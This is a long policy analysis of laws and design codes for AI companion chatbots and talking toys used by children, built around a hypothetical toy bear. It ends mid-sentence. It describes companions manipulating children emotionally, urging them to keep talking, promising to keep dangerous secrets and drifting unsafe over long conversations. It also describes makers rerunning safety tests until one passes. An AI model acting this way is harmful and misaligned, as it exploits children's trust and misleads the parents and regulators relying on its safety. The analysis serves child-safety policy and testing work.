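A company has to meet whichever of the 15 standards are relevant to its service. The broadest makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. The company can still pursue a profit, but it can't treat the child's interests as secondary when the two conflict, as they would if a bear that kept Ella talking past her bedtime also sold more subscriptions.

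A company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to children and how the company will address them. Besides privacy, the ICO's list of risks includes physical harm, grooming, harmful content, compulsive use and lost sleep. The company has to consider how likely and how severe each harm is, so a rare but severe harm can count as a high risk. It must finish the assessment before launch and repeat it before making significant changes to how it processes data. Swapping Barnaby's model for a cheaper one arguably counts as such a change.

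Under the standard on age, a company should either establish its users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or protect all users as if they might be children. Children share toys, so a connected device should by default suit any child who uses it.

The standard on detrimental use forbids using children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. It also calls for caution about features that prolong use while the evidence on them is unsettled. Companies should present the choice to continue neutrally, without suggesting that children will lose out if they stop. Miko 3's answer that it would feel very sad if a researcher left seems unlikely to meet that test, although the standard applies only where a product uses personal data to hold a child's attention.

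Another standard requires companies to keep their published promises. A company that advertises its service as suitable for a certain age range needs systems to ensure that it is.

The nudging standard covers only design that leads children to hand over unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy protections. Barnaby's plea for one more story would instead fall under the standard on detrimental use. His friendly question about which school Ella goes to fits the nudging standard better, especially since the ICO warns against exploiting children's need for affirmation to get more data from them.

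Profiling, which includes automatically analysing a child's preferences and behaviour, has to be off by default unless it is essential to the service or the company has a compelling reason that serves the child. Barnaby's notes on Ella's likes and fears could well count as profiling. The ICO interprets "essential" narrowly, and Barnaby could tell bedtime stories without knowing that Ella dislikes the dark, though his maker might argue that a bear without a memory is a different product.

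Makers of connected toys must make it clear when a toy is recording, collect no personal data while it is on standby, and let families switch the connection off easily. PIRG raised this issue in 2026 when it complained that Curio's rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on.

### Where the code stands in December 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the code a firmer legal basis. When designing their products, online services that children are likely to use must now take into account that children merit specific protection and have different needs at different ages. This change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The ICO's *Using children's information* explains that a company that already conforms to the code will probably meet the new duty. The ICO updated its general guidance on children's data in May 2026, but has marked its short public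 guide, *The Children's Code*, as under review because of the Act.

The code came into force two years before ChatGPT, and none of its 15 standards deals specifically with generated speech. The ICO has since said little about chatbots. The *Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*, sent to a government consultation in May 2026, covers social media, recommendation systems and mobile games but not chatbots. That month, however, an ICO official said the regulator was interested in how chatbots gather and use personal data from individual users over time, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*. This is the right focus for companions, because their memory of a user makes them personal.

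The ICO also has to write a new code on AI and automated decisions. Shadow AI Watch reports that the regulations requiring it came into force on 12 May 2026 and that the code must include guidance on children's data. The ICO was still working on it that month.

In July 2026 the UK government announced that chatbots would have to introduce mandatory breaks for under-18s, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* had reported that regulations for the government's wider restrictions were due by Christmas and would take effect from spring 2027. Responsibility is also split, because Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal content and content harmful to children. In November, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions.

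Enforcement is probably a bigger weakness than the wording. In March 2025 the ICO formally demanded information from TikTok about how its recommendation system uses children's data. TikTok appealed, and 14 months later the appeal was still pending and TikTok still didn't have to hand anything over. An investigation of Barnaby would need similar internal material, such as his system prompt, Ella's stored notes and complete conversations. 5Rights, a children's charity that has campaigned for this kind of regulation for years, complains in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the ICO has enforced the code piecemeal and has not confirmed any service as fully compliant. 5Rights is hardly neutral, but the ICO's own account of its delays supports the complaint.

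The same article credits companies with improvements such as better default privacy settings. Anyone can check a default setting by opening a new account, but without the company's help, the ICO has few ways to check how a companion treats a child after a month of conversations.

### Codes elsewhere

The 5Rights *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) is more directly relevant because it was written for AI systems. It requires developers and deployers to identify, evaluate and mitigate foreseeable risks to children, and lists actions for each stage of a system's life. It therefore applies to both the developer who trains Barnaby's model and the toy company that writes his prompt. The weakness of persona-level safety is now a foreseeable risk, so a maker following the code could hardly leave long conversations out of its evaluation. However, the code comes from a charity, and regulators cannot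 fine a company for ignoring it.

The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark for judging compliance with the Act's duty to protect minors, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). A platform that bans minors in its terms still has this duty if nothing effective keeps them out, according to 5Rights' *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025).

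The guidelines' scope fits AI toys poorly. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public at their request. An app where people publish characters for strangers to use might fit that definition, but a toy that talks privately with a child probably doesn't. The guidelines also exempt most firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, which could easily include a company that puts someone else's model in a plush toy.

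Australia's codes explicitly mention companions. Industry bodies drafted nine codes on age-restricted material. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*, three took effect in December 2025 and the other six in March 2026. During the drafting, eSafety objected that the measures for companion chatbots didn't extend to chatbots inside social media and messaging services, and the industry revised the codes before eSafety registered them.

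Under the final codes, a companion must either check users' ages or be unable to generate material such as sexually explicit content for child users, and it must provide crisis and mental health information. A company that defies a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Checking ages doesn't help if the product is meant for children, so its maker would have to stop it from generating such material.

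The Australian codes are the closest of these to a content rule, which makes them easier to enforce. An inspector who gets a sexually explicit story out of a children's app has strong evidence of a breach. But the codes' main duties wouldn't cover a bear that promises a lonely child it will never leave. eSafety separately urges companies to build safety into companions at every stage, which is closer to a design duty.

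IEEE 2089, a standard from a professional association of engineers, sets out processes for making a service age-appropriate throughout its development, delivery and distribution (IEEE, 2021). It is based on the 5Rights principles. An auditor could check a toy company's records to see whether it followed these processes, but even good records wouldn't show how Barnaby answers when Ella asks him to keep a secret.

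### What evidence each standard calls for

Makers often support their safety claims with tests that ask a fresh model one question at a time. How much these tests prove depends on the standard. The table covers the parts of the British code that matter most for companions. The code doesn't specify these tests.

| Standard | Evidence that a companion meets it | Could a single-question test supply it? |
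|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Safe replies throughout conversations as long as children's own, including when a child resists help | No, it covers only the opening reply |
| Impact assessment | An estimate of how likely each harm is for a child over months of use | It supplies a starting figure at most |
| Age | A reliable way to establish age, and replies that suit each age group | Partly, for the fit of the first reply |
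| Detrimental use | Replies to a child who wants to stop, with and without stored memory | Only for a child with no history |
| Published promises | Systems that keep each claim true in normal use | It can disprove a claim but not establish one |
| Nudging | A count of how often the companion seeks personal details it doesn't need | Only for questions in the first reply |
| Connected toys | Inspection of the recording light, off switch and network traffic | No, conversation is the wrong thing to test |

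A best-interests duty applies to every turn of a conversation. If Ella talks to Barnaby for 20 turns, a test of opening questions doesn't reproduce the conditions under which he gives the other 19 replies. This gap matters because most of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues in Liao and colleagues' tests began with a safe reply.

The standard makes the child's interests a primary consideration in design. It doesn't guarantee any particular reply, so one bad reply at turn 20 wouldn't prove a breach. But the company must have considered how its product behaves that late in a conversation. If it knows children talk for half an hour and tests only opening questions, it has not considered most of what the product does.

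Scale is also a problem for the impact assessment. Suppose a single-question test finds that 0.1% of Barnaby's replies are unsafe, and his maker enters the likelihood of harm as "remote". Ella hears 20 replies a night on 300 nights a year, or 6,000 replies a year. At a constant 0.1%, she would hear about six unsafe replies a year, and her chance of hearing at least one would be more than 99% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, treating the replies as independent). If the company sold 10,000 bears to children like her, the bears would give about 60,000 unsafe replies a year. Many of these might be minor, which is why the assessment also has to cover severity. But "remote" would be wrong even if Barnaby's safety never degraded, and if it did, the figures would be higher.

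Single-question tests are most useful for checking the standard on age. Arif and colleagues used them to show that replies improve when the prompt states a child's age range. A maker could ask Barnaby the same question once for a five-year-old and once for a ten-year-old, and check that the answers differ sensibly. The maker would need a longer test to find out whether he still speaks to Ella as a seven-year-old half an hour later, or what he does when her teenage cousin picks him up.

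To test for detrimental use of data, the maker could have a simulated child say goodbye to Barnaby in a new conversation, after a long one, and with months of stored notes. If he pleads with her to stay only when he has the notes, the use of her data is clearly part of the problem. If he pleads every time, the cause is more likely to be his prompt or the model's training. That would be just as bad for Ella, but the maker could more plausibly argue that it falls outside a standard about data.

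A published promise of safety is easier to disprove than to prove. A few questions about history were enough to disprove the claim that the Contixo cat offered safe roleplay. Good answers to opening questions could not have proved it, because roleplay takes many turns. Makers could reduce their exposure by promising less. A company that has tested ten-minute conversations could say so on the box, although this would fit awkwardly with marketing the toy as a best friend.

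The Australian duty to prevent explicit material is lopsided in the same way. In PIRG's 2025 tests, the Kumma bear discussed sex in explicit detail only in longer conversations, so an inspector who asked only opening questions could have missed it.

### Whether rules about data fit generated speech

The British code's measures against harmful content include tagging items, using human moderators and following existing film and game ratings. These measures suit a feed of videos, where each item exists before the child sees it, but nobody can rate Barnaby's replies in advance. The ICO also says that it does not regulate content.

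Suppose Ella asks how to light a match and Barnaby explains. The answer is dangerous, but he would have given it to any child, without using stored facts about her. Turning off profiling or improving privacy settings wouldn't have prevented it. His maker could reasonably argue that the problem is what the product said, and that a data protection regulator shouldn't police that.

5Rights argues that the existing code can already protect children from AI if the ICO enforces all of it. This is largely convincing, because several of the standards concern results rather than a particular technology. A duty to put a child's interests first applies to a spoken sentence as readily as to a video feed. The ICO also distinguishes material that other people post from material that a company serves to a child based on her data, and it holds the company responsible for serving the latter even if someone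 else made it. The case for holding Barnaby's maker responsible is stronger still, since its own software composes his replies from Ella's words and the notes it keeps on her.

This works best for harms that grow out of the relationship. When Barnaby uses what he knows about Ella's loneliness to keep her talking, he is using her personal data against her interests, so the code applies well. It works less well for the match, where the duty to keep published promises is a better basis. Nearly every maker of a children's toy claims that it is suitable for children, and that claim covers what the toy says as well as what it stores. This duty would be harder to apply to a general chatbot whose maker promises much less.

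So the objection is right about some of the code's measures but not about its main duties. A more serious problem is that those duties set no threshold. The ICO describes the standards as flexible, so companies can meet them in their own way. One company could support its impact assessment with 500 opening questions and another with 500 half-hour conversations, and the code doesn't specify which is enough. The code already recommends testing algorithms to see whether protective measures work, so the ICO wouldn't need a new principle to ask for the longer test. In its coming AI code, it could require companies to test a companion over conversations as long as the ones children have with it.

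## What chatbot laws require

American states have started to pass laws specifically about chatbots that children talk to, and these laws are more detailed than the British code. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 states that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California and New York have gone furthest. Britain plans to make breaks mandatory but has not yet issued the regulations.

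### California's first law

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general chatbots. The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Barnaby remembers Ella and calls himself her friend, so he would count as a companion chatbot.

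Under SB 243, every operator needs a protocol to stop its companion producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that companions may not suit some minors, and make clear that the companion isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. From July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell the child that they are talking to an AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content, and suggest a break at least every three hours. At the pace assumed earlier, Ella and Barnaby would have about 280 exchanges before the first suggested break.

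### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California replaced the rules for known minors with a much longer set, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) does not delay the repeal of the old rules, so they seem to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of their replacements start.

The law first requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Phones and computers will send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. If no bracket is sent, as in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. The state's proposed rules for this accept government identification, facial age estimates and some cryptographic checks, but not the user's word. A nine-year-old could therefore no longer switch off the protections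 by typing that she is 25, but she might still get the adult version on her mother's phone.

An operator that admits children must document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially changed companion. The operator must summarise the results of any tests for harm to children, describe the methods and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It could cite KORA, whose conversations last three turns by default, and argue that this benchmark was enough.

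An earlier draft required operators to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, but the final text doesn't mention any of these. Data from actual use would have been the best way to bring long conversations into the assessment. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) objected that a new product has no such data before launch. This is true, but a company updating an existing companion would usually have it.

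By default, the companion must not carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications, and it must limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety, so Barnaby's maker could still keep a record of warning signs for a guard model.

An hour is still longer than the tests behind most safety claims. Ella and Barnaby could have about 95 exchanges in that time, nearly five times as many as in the longest conversations in Mock and colleagues' tests.

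The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. These include claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support, discouraging breaks and attempting a diagnosis. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a single bad reply doesn't prove a breach. But a teen-aware prompt hardly reduced diagnosis failures in Mock and colleagues' study, so a company that relied only on a similar prompt would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

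Operators also need a crisis protocol for children that covers suicide and self-harm. If they determine that a threat is credible and imminent, they must either give the child a direct way to reach a helpline or notify a linked parent, provided that notifying the parent doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm.

### Who sees the audits

Large operators must have an independent child safety audit by January 2029, and every two years after that. They also need one before releasing a major change that their own assessment shows to be riskier. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most AI toy makers and many smaller apps.

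The auditor reports on whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the tests the operator ran on its safeguards. The law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the companion. An audit could therefore confirm that a company tested Barnaby as planned, even if the plan covered only opening questions.

Few people will see the full report. The operator sends a summary to California's attorney general and publishes a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but the operator can redact trade secrets, and the report stays confidential. Earlier drafts of the law would have given researchers some access to audit data. Parents will also be able to read a child safety policy that describes the operator's safeguards in general terms, but the policy needn't include test results.

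### New York's twelve banned features

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that minors must not encounter:

| Banned feature | How it might apply to Barnaby |
|---|---|
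| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I'm a sleepy old bear" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "I'm your best friend" |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | "I'd be so sad without you" |
| Flattery | "You're the cleverest girl I know" |
| Unprompted questions about the user's feelings | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| Using personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "Is Tom still being mean?" |
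| Deceiving minors about being a machine | Denying that there is a computer inside him |
| Other simulated companionship that the attorney general bans | Depends on future rules |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Advice on skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy about their conversations, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell Mum we talked" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safeguards | One more story instead of a crisis message |
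| Sexually explicit content | A sexual story |

The rule in the first row may ban the character itself, since a talking bear is a fictional character that is alive. If so, a maker would have to replace Barnaby with something that sounds more like a machine, at least for users in New York, because adding careful instructions to the bear's prompt would hardly be enough to comply.

Some of these bans could make a companion less safe. The limit on personal information has no exception for safety, so if Ella hinted on Monday that someone was hurting her, Barnaby might not be allowed to use that on Wednesday. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings could also discourage a chatbot from following up on indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots already often miss. An older New York law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, still requires companions to detect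 and respond to suicidal thoughts that users express, but a hint may not count as expressing them.

The wording also leaves a gap. When Ella asks Barnaby not to tell anyone about the stranger, he might answer, "Your secret's safe with me." That reply doesn't clearly encourage her to keep quiet about their conversations or to avoid help, and California's ban on discouraging a child from telling an adult might not cover it either. New York could still treat the promise as implying a personal relationship, but that describes the danger poorly.

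A violation can cost up to $25,000. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Common Sense Media's founder, who called the law the country's strongest AI safety law for children. Common Sense Media helped develop the bill, so its praise isn't independent. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, telling a seven-year-old that her drawing is lovely might count as banned flattery.

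### Keeping the product away from children

California's *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) also bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product intended for play by children under 16. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1, according to the California Senate. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, argued that the pause gives the state time to set safety standards.

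The law pauses sales, but it doesn't make families give up toys they already own. Ella could keep her bear in California, and its operator would still have to follow Adam's Law. The pause also doesn't cover apps. If Barnaby's maker put the same character, prompt and model in a tablet app, it could sell the app as long as it met the other duties.

The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for all minors. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. It went on the Senate calendar on 11 May, and the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor lists no vote by the full Senate.

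Congress has several competing proposals. The SAFE KIDS Act would set child safety and privacy duties for chatbot providers instead of a ban (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The GUARD Act would let states keep their own protections, but a draft Senate AI bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A company preparing for California's rules therefore can't be sure they will survive.

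### What would still work if the character gave way

These duties differ in how much they depend on the companion's behaviour:

| What the duty acts on | California | New York | If the character gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's words | 14 kinds of behaviour to prevent | Most of the twelve features | Works only if something outside the character checks the replies |
| The product's design | Memory and notifications off, time limits, crisis protocol | Limit on using personal information | Time limits and memory settings would still work; a crisis protocol would need separate detection |
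| Access by children | Age checks or protection for all; toy pause | Age checks, or the banned features removed for everyone | Still works, as far as the age checks do |
| Proof | Risk assessment, safety policy, audit | None | Can't stop a bad reply, but might reveal the weakness first |

The longest lists cover what the character says. They specify what a company must prevent but not how, so a company could respond by pasting all 14 Californian items into Barnaby's prompt. That would probably help, as explicit rules about emotional dependence did in Mock and colleagues' tests, but it would still be persona-level safety. A time limit is much less ambitious, but nothing Ella says to Barnaby can change it.

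### Long conversations in the laws

New York's bans apply "at any point during" an interaction, so a reply at turn 40 counts as much as the first. A company that tested only opening questions would have little idea whether it complied. But the law doesn't require testing, and the attorney general would mostly have to rely on complaints, lawsuits and investigations to find failures that occur late in a conversation.

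California's Adam's Law directly addresses the weakening of safeguards over time. If a companion for 16- and 17-year-olds has memory on by default, the operator must have effective controls against the "risk of degradation" of its safety measures. The law's examples include stopping the companion from using memory to extend earlier conversations on risky topics, and "limits on multiturn conversations".

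But the rule is narrow. For this age group, a stored conversation that the teenager can reopen doesn't count as memory unless the company uses it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could return to the same conversation every evening for months, with as much of the earlier text as fits in the model's context window, and the degradation rule wouldn't apply. The rule also doesn't apply when a parent turns memory on for a ten-year-old. The risk assessment, which covers children of every age, doesn't mention degradation or require tests over several turns.

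Adam's Law also requires operators to remind children periodically, during extended use, that they are talking to an AI. These reminders might incidentally help correct a model's drift. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a short reminder placed in the conversation brought a drifting model's answers much closer to the usual assistant's. The law allows operators to put the notice in the model's context, where it might have a similar effect, or only on the screen, where it couldn't.

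### Exclude children or make companions safer?

Some of the strongest support for exclusion comes from bereaved families. According to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), more than 400 parents urged the Senate committee to act on the GUARD Act, and the mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended the vote. Other groups would let children use chatbots, but not ones that act as friends. For example, a Californian teachers' union wanted Adam's Law to ban companions programmed to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

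The evidence on persona-level safety is a good argument for excluding children from AI companions. Nobody has shown that a companion stays safe through months of conversation with a child, and a child who can't use one isn't exposed if it fails. The ban also works the same way regardless of the model's quality.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a version of this approach, AB 1064, which would have banned chatbots for minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsday (2025) quotes his objection that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using them. He was probably right about the effect, because a company can make such replies rare, but with current language models it can hardly guarantee that no conversation will produce one. Supporters of the bill could answer that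 a product that can't meet this standard shouldn't be sold to children.

Adam's Law is meant to make AI companions safer, but it also gives companies a reason to exclude children. An operator that excludes them only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, which is much cheaper than risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s before the law passed.

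Excluding children works only as well as the age check. Many American children already use chatbots before the usual minimum age of 13. Better checks might reduce that a lot, but children who got past them would probably get the adult product, without parental controls or a time limit. The law must also define which chatbots are off limits to children. A narrow definition would miss teenagers who use ChatGPT as a friend, while a broad one could take away a homework tool. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised this last objection to an earlier version of New York's bill.

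These problems are much smaller for toys. Shops can stop selling talking toys without checking anyone's age, and young children don't need them for homework. A temporary pause on sales of these toys therefore seems reasonable, even if banning chatbots for 17-year-olds would be a mistake.

### What business groups got right

In April, the Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, although it welcomed the general approach of letting children use AI with protections. It argued that the standard of "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child" is too vague, because children differ so much in age and resilience. It also warned that there are few qualified auditors and no clear standards for auditing something as complex as how a platform affects minors.

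The legislature kept the definition of psychological harm but made other concessions. It dropped punitive damages, required audits every two years instead of every year, and removed researchers' access to audit data. The objection that there is no standard for testing a companion is correct, and the final law doesn't set one. Without a standard, an auditor will mostly check paperwork. But this is a better argument for writing one than for having no audit. Removing researchers' access makes the problem worse, since they could have helped find out which tests predict harm.

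TechNet, another industry group, objected that the same time limits would apply to a companion app and to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes legal time limits, along with bans, content restrictions and age checks for every user. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, she favours parental controls and a "child flag" that parents can set on a device.

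Ambrose links many of these proposals to a weak story about online addiction. A better reason for time limits is that each additional reply is another chance for the companion to fail. That reason holds even if no child is addicted. It doesn't justify a limit of exactly one hour, though, and it is weaker for a tool with a very low failure rate. TechNet's complaint would be weaker if the limit depended on how long the company had shown its product to be safe.

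The child flag is close to California's age signal, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over children whose parents never set the flag. These children would look like adults under Ambrose's proposal, whereas Adam's Law says the operator must find another way to determine their age or protect everyone.

### Privacy and free speech

Age checks affect adults too, because a service has to check everyone to find out which users are children. Some users will have to submit a face scan or an identity document. California's device signal is less intrusive because it sends the app only an age bracket. New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It also generally requires them to delete the data after the check.

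In practice, New York's law requires a company to check users' ages or remove the features banned for minors for everyone. The company can offer those features only if it has also used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, which on its own might suggest that a company could avoid checking. The Business Council complained that the two provisions contradict each other.

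Parental controls raise a different privacy problem because they can expose a teenager's conversations. They can also impose rules that don't suit the family. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that another federal bill would impose such rules. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad.

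American courts haven't decided how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's replies. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI rejected the company's free-speech defence, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. The Californian committee's analysis relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that software has no speech rights but that restricting it can violate people's rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as a system acts more independently of any human choice.

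If courts adopt that view, persona rules may be harder to defend than rules about a companion's worst failures. The toy company's staff wrote Barnaby's character, so his gentle opinions and claims to be a bear express their choices, but nobody there chose the reply in which he explains how to light a match. New York's ban on opinions and simulated feelings would therefore be more open to challenge than its ban on promoting self-harm. Time limits and memory settings would probably be easier to defend than either ban, because they apply whatever the companion says.

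## What a meaningful safety assurance would have to show

The British code and California's law both expect companies to assess risks to children, but neither sets a test that a companion must pass. An assurance would fill that gap with evidence, checked by someone independent of the maker, that a stated safety claim about a product is true. The claim has to be precise enough that a test could prove it wrong.

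Many claims about AI toys are too vague to test. kidSAFE is an American programme that awards seals to children's digital products. Its *OFFICIAL MEMBERSHIP PAGE* for Grok, Curio's stuffed rocket, describes the toy as a voice-powered buddy for children aged three and up. An age label on a wooden train mostly means that there are no small parts to swallow, but on a toy that composes its own sentences, it is unclear what result would show that the label was wrong. A toy that explained how to light matches to one child in a million might still deserve the label, but one that did so for one child in 50 surely wouldn't.

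Barnaby's maker could claim this instead:

> When a child aged 6 to 8 tells Barnaby 4.2 a dangerous secret in English, Barnaby promises to keep it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations (95% confidence). This covers conversations of up to 60 exchanges, with 30 days of stored notes, including those where the child asks again, appeals to friendship or refuses to tell an adult.

Each part closes a loophole:

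| Part of the claim | For Barnaby | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Version 4.2, with its model, prompt, filters and settings | The maker switches to a cheaper model and keeps the label |
| Age range | 6 to 8 | Tests with simulated teenagers support a label for small children |
| Harm | Promising to keep a dangerous secret | Good results on swearing hide bad ones on secrecy |
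| Pressure | Asking again, appealing to friendship, refusing help | The simulated child gives up at once |
| Length and memory | 60 exchanges, 30 days of notes | A three-turn test stands in for a whole evening |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | The maker can call any result "rare" |
| Confidence | 95% | Ten clean conversations count as proof |

The claim covers only one harm, so the maker would need a list of such claims. The list would help parents see which harms nobody had tested.

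### What to test

Testers should use the product as sold, because a company's description of it may be wrong. Miko, the maker of the Miko 3 robot, told Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal that parents could set time limits. But PIRG had found that the limits applied only to a companion phone app and not to the robot itself (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). In their letter to Miko, the senators also had to ask which AI models its products used.

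Testing only by voice would be slow. At the pace assumed earlier, a 60-exchange conversation takes 38 minutes, so 3,000 of them would take ten bears about eight days of nonstop talking. A more practical test would run most conversations as text through the same software, and a smaller number aloud to catch speech-recognition errors.

The simulated child should push back, refuse help and hint at problems. Mock and colleagues' matched conversations show how to test the effects of pushback and refusal. Hints matter because children may not report danger plainly. Mock and colleagues could read the reasoning of nine chatbots, which treated a warning sign as a safety concern in that reasoning 89% of the time after a full disclosure, but only 79% after a partial one. A test in which Ella always explains exactly what the stranger wants would make Barnaby look safer than he is.

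The test conversations should be as long as real ones, and the maker can check its own records to see how long those are. If it tests up to 60 exchanges, it could also make the bear say goodnight at that point, so that no child has a longer conversation than the tests covered. Stored memory should be on during testing if it will be on for children. Testers could have a simulated child talk to Barnaby on 30 simulated evenings, let his software write its own notes, and then begin the test. That is more realistic than adding one sentence to the context saying that the two are old friends.

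### What to count

The tests should produce a score for each conversation and one for each reply. The conversation score is closer to what a parent wants to know, which is how likely something is to go wrong on a given night. The reply scores help explain why. Suppose two toy bears each fail in 10% of 60-exchange conversations, but one is equally likely to fail at any point and the other fails only after the fortieth exchange. Ending conversations at 40 exchanges would eliminate the second bear's failures but would only reduce the first bear's failure rate to about 7%.

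Timing also matters. Under Mock and colleagues' criteria, a chatbot gets a full pass only if its next reply directs a teenager in immediate suicidal danger to a crisis line or emergency services.

A test that counts only harmful replies would give a perfect score to a chatbot that answered every message by changing the subject. Half of Mock and colleagues' 22 criteria therefore require the chatbot to do something, such as check for danger or respond to a report of abuse. An assurance should separately report how often the chatbot fails to give needed help, because a stricter filter can reduce harmful replies while leaving more children without help.

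Testers also have to decide how to count missing or incomplete replies. Mock and colleagues left 208 attempts unscored because a reply was blocked, empty or cut off, or because the request failed. That is reasonable when comparing models. But if Ella tells Barnaby that someone is hurting her and he doesn't answer, a product test should count that as a failure because she has had no help.

### Who tests, and when

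A test result applies only to the version tested, so each new model needs a new test. Adam's Law already requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. But a maker may not know whether an update is substantial until it has tested it. A maker could solve this by running the full test on every new model and a smaller, fixed set of conversations after every change to the prompt.

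The maker should register the pass mark and test plan before testing starts. Otherwise it can repeat the test until a version passes by chance. If Barnaby's true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 3,000 conversations would be about 5%. A maker that tried 20 versions of the prompt, each with that failure rate, would have a 64% chance of at least one clean result (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it published only that result, Barnaby would appear to have passed. The plan should therefore commit the maker to reporting every run.

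Testers should be independent of the maker, though the maker can pay them. Under Adam's Law, according to the text published by GovBuddy, an operator may pay its auditor, but no part of the payment can depend on the result. Testers also need more access than an ordinary customer has, including the exact prompt and a way to run thousands of conversations.

Even a good test will miss things that children do, so a company should also collect and report incidents. JCOTS says the lack of incident reporting and of independent, verifiable safety testing makes the risks harder to understand. From July 2027, California will require operators to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and its attorney general must set up a separate complaints system by January 2028. But the law doesn't require operators to publish how many reports they receive. Reports will also miss many failures, since a seven-year-old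 who is pleased that her bear will keep a secret has no reason to complain.

Finally, the results should be public, including the number of conversations, the failures, the uncertainty and some examples. The tester may need to keep some material private. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some involve requests for suicide methods.

### How many clean conversations are enough

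Suppose testers run 3,000 conversations and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent conversations all pass is:

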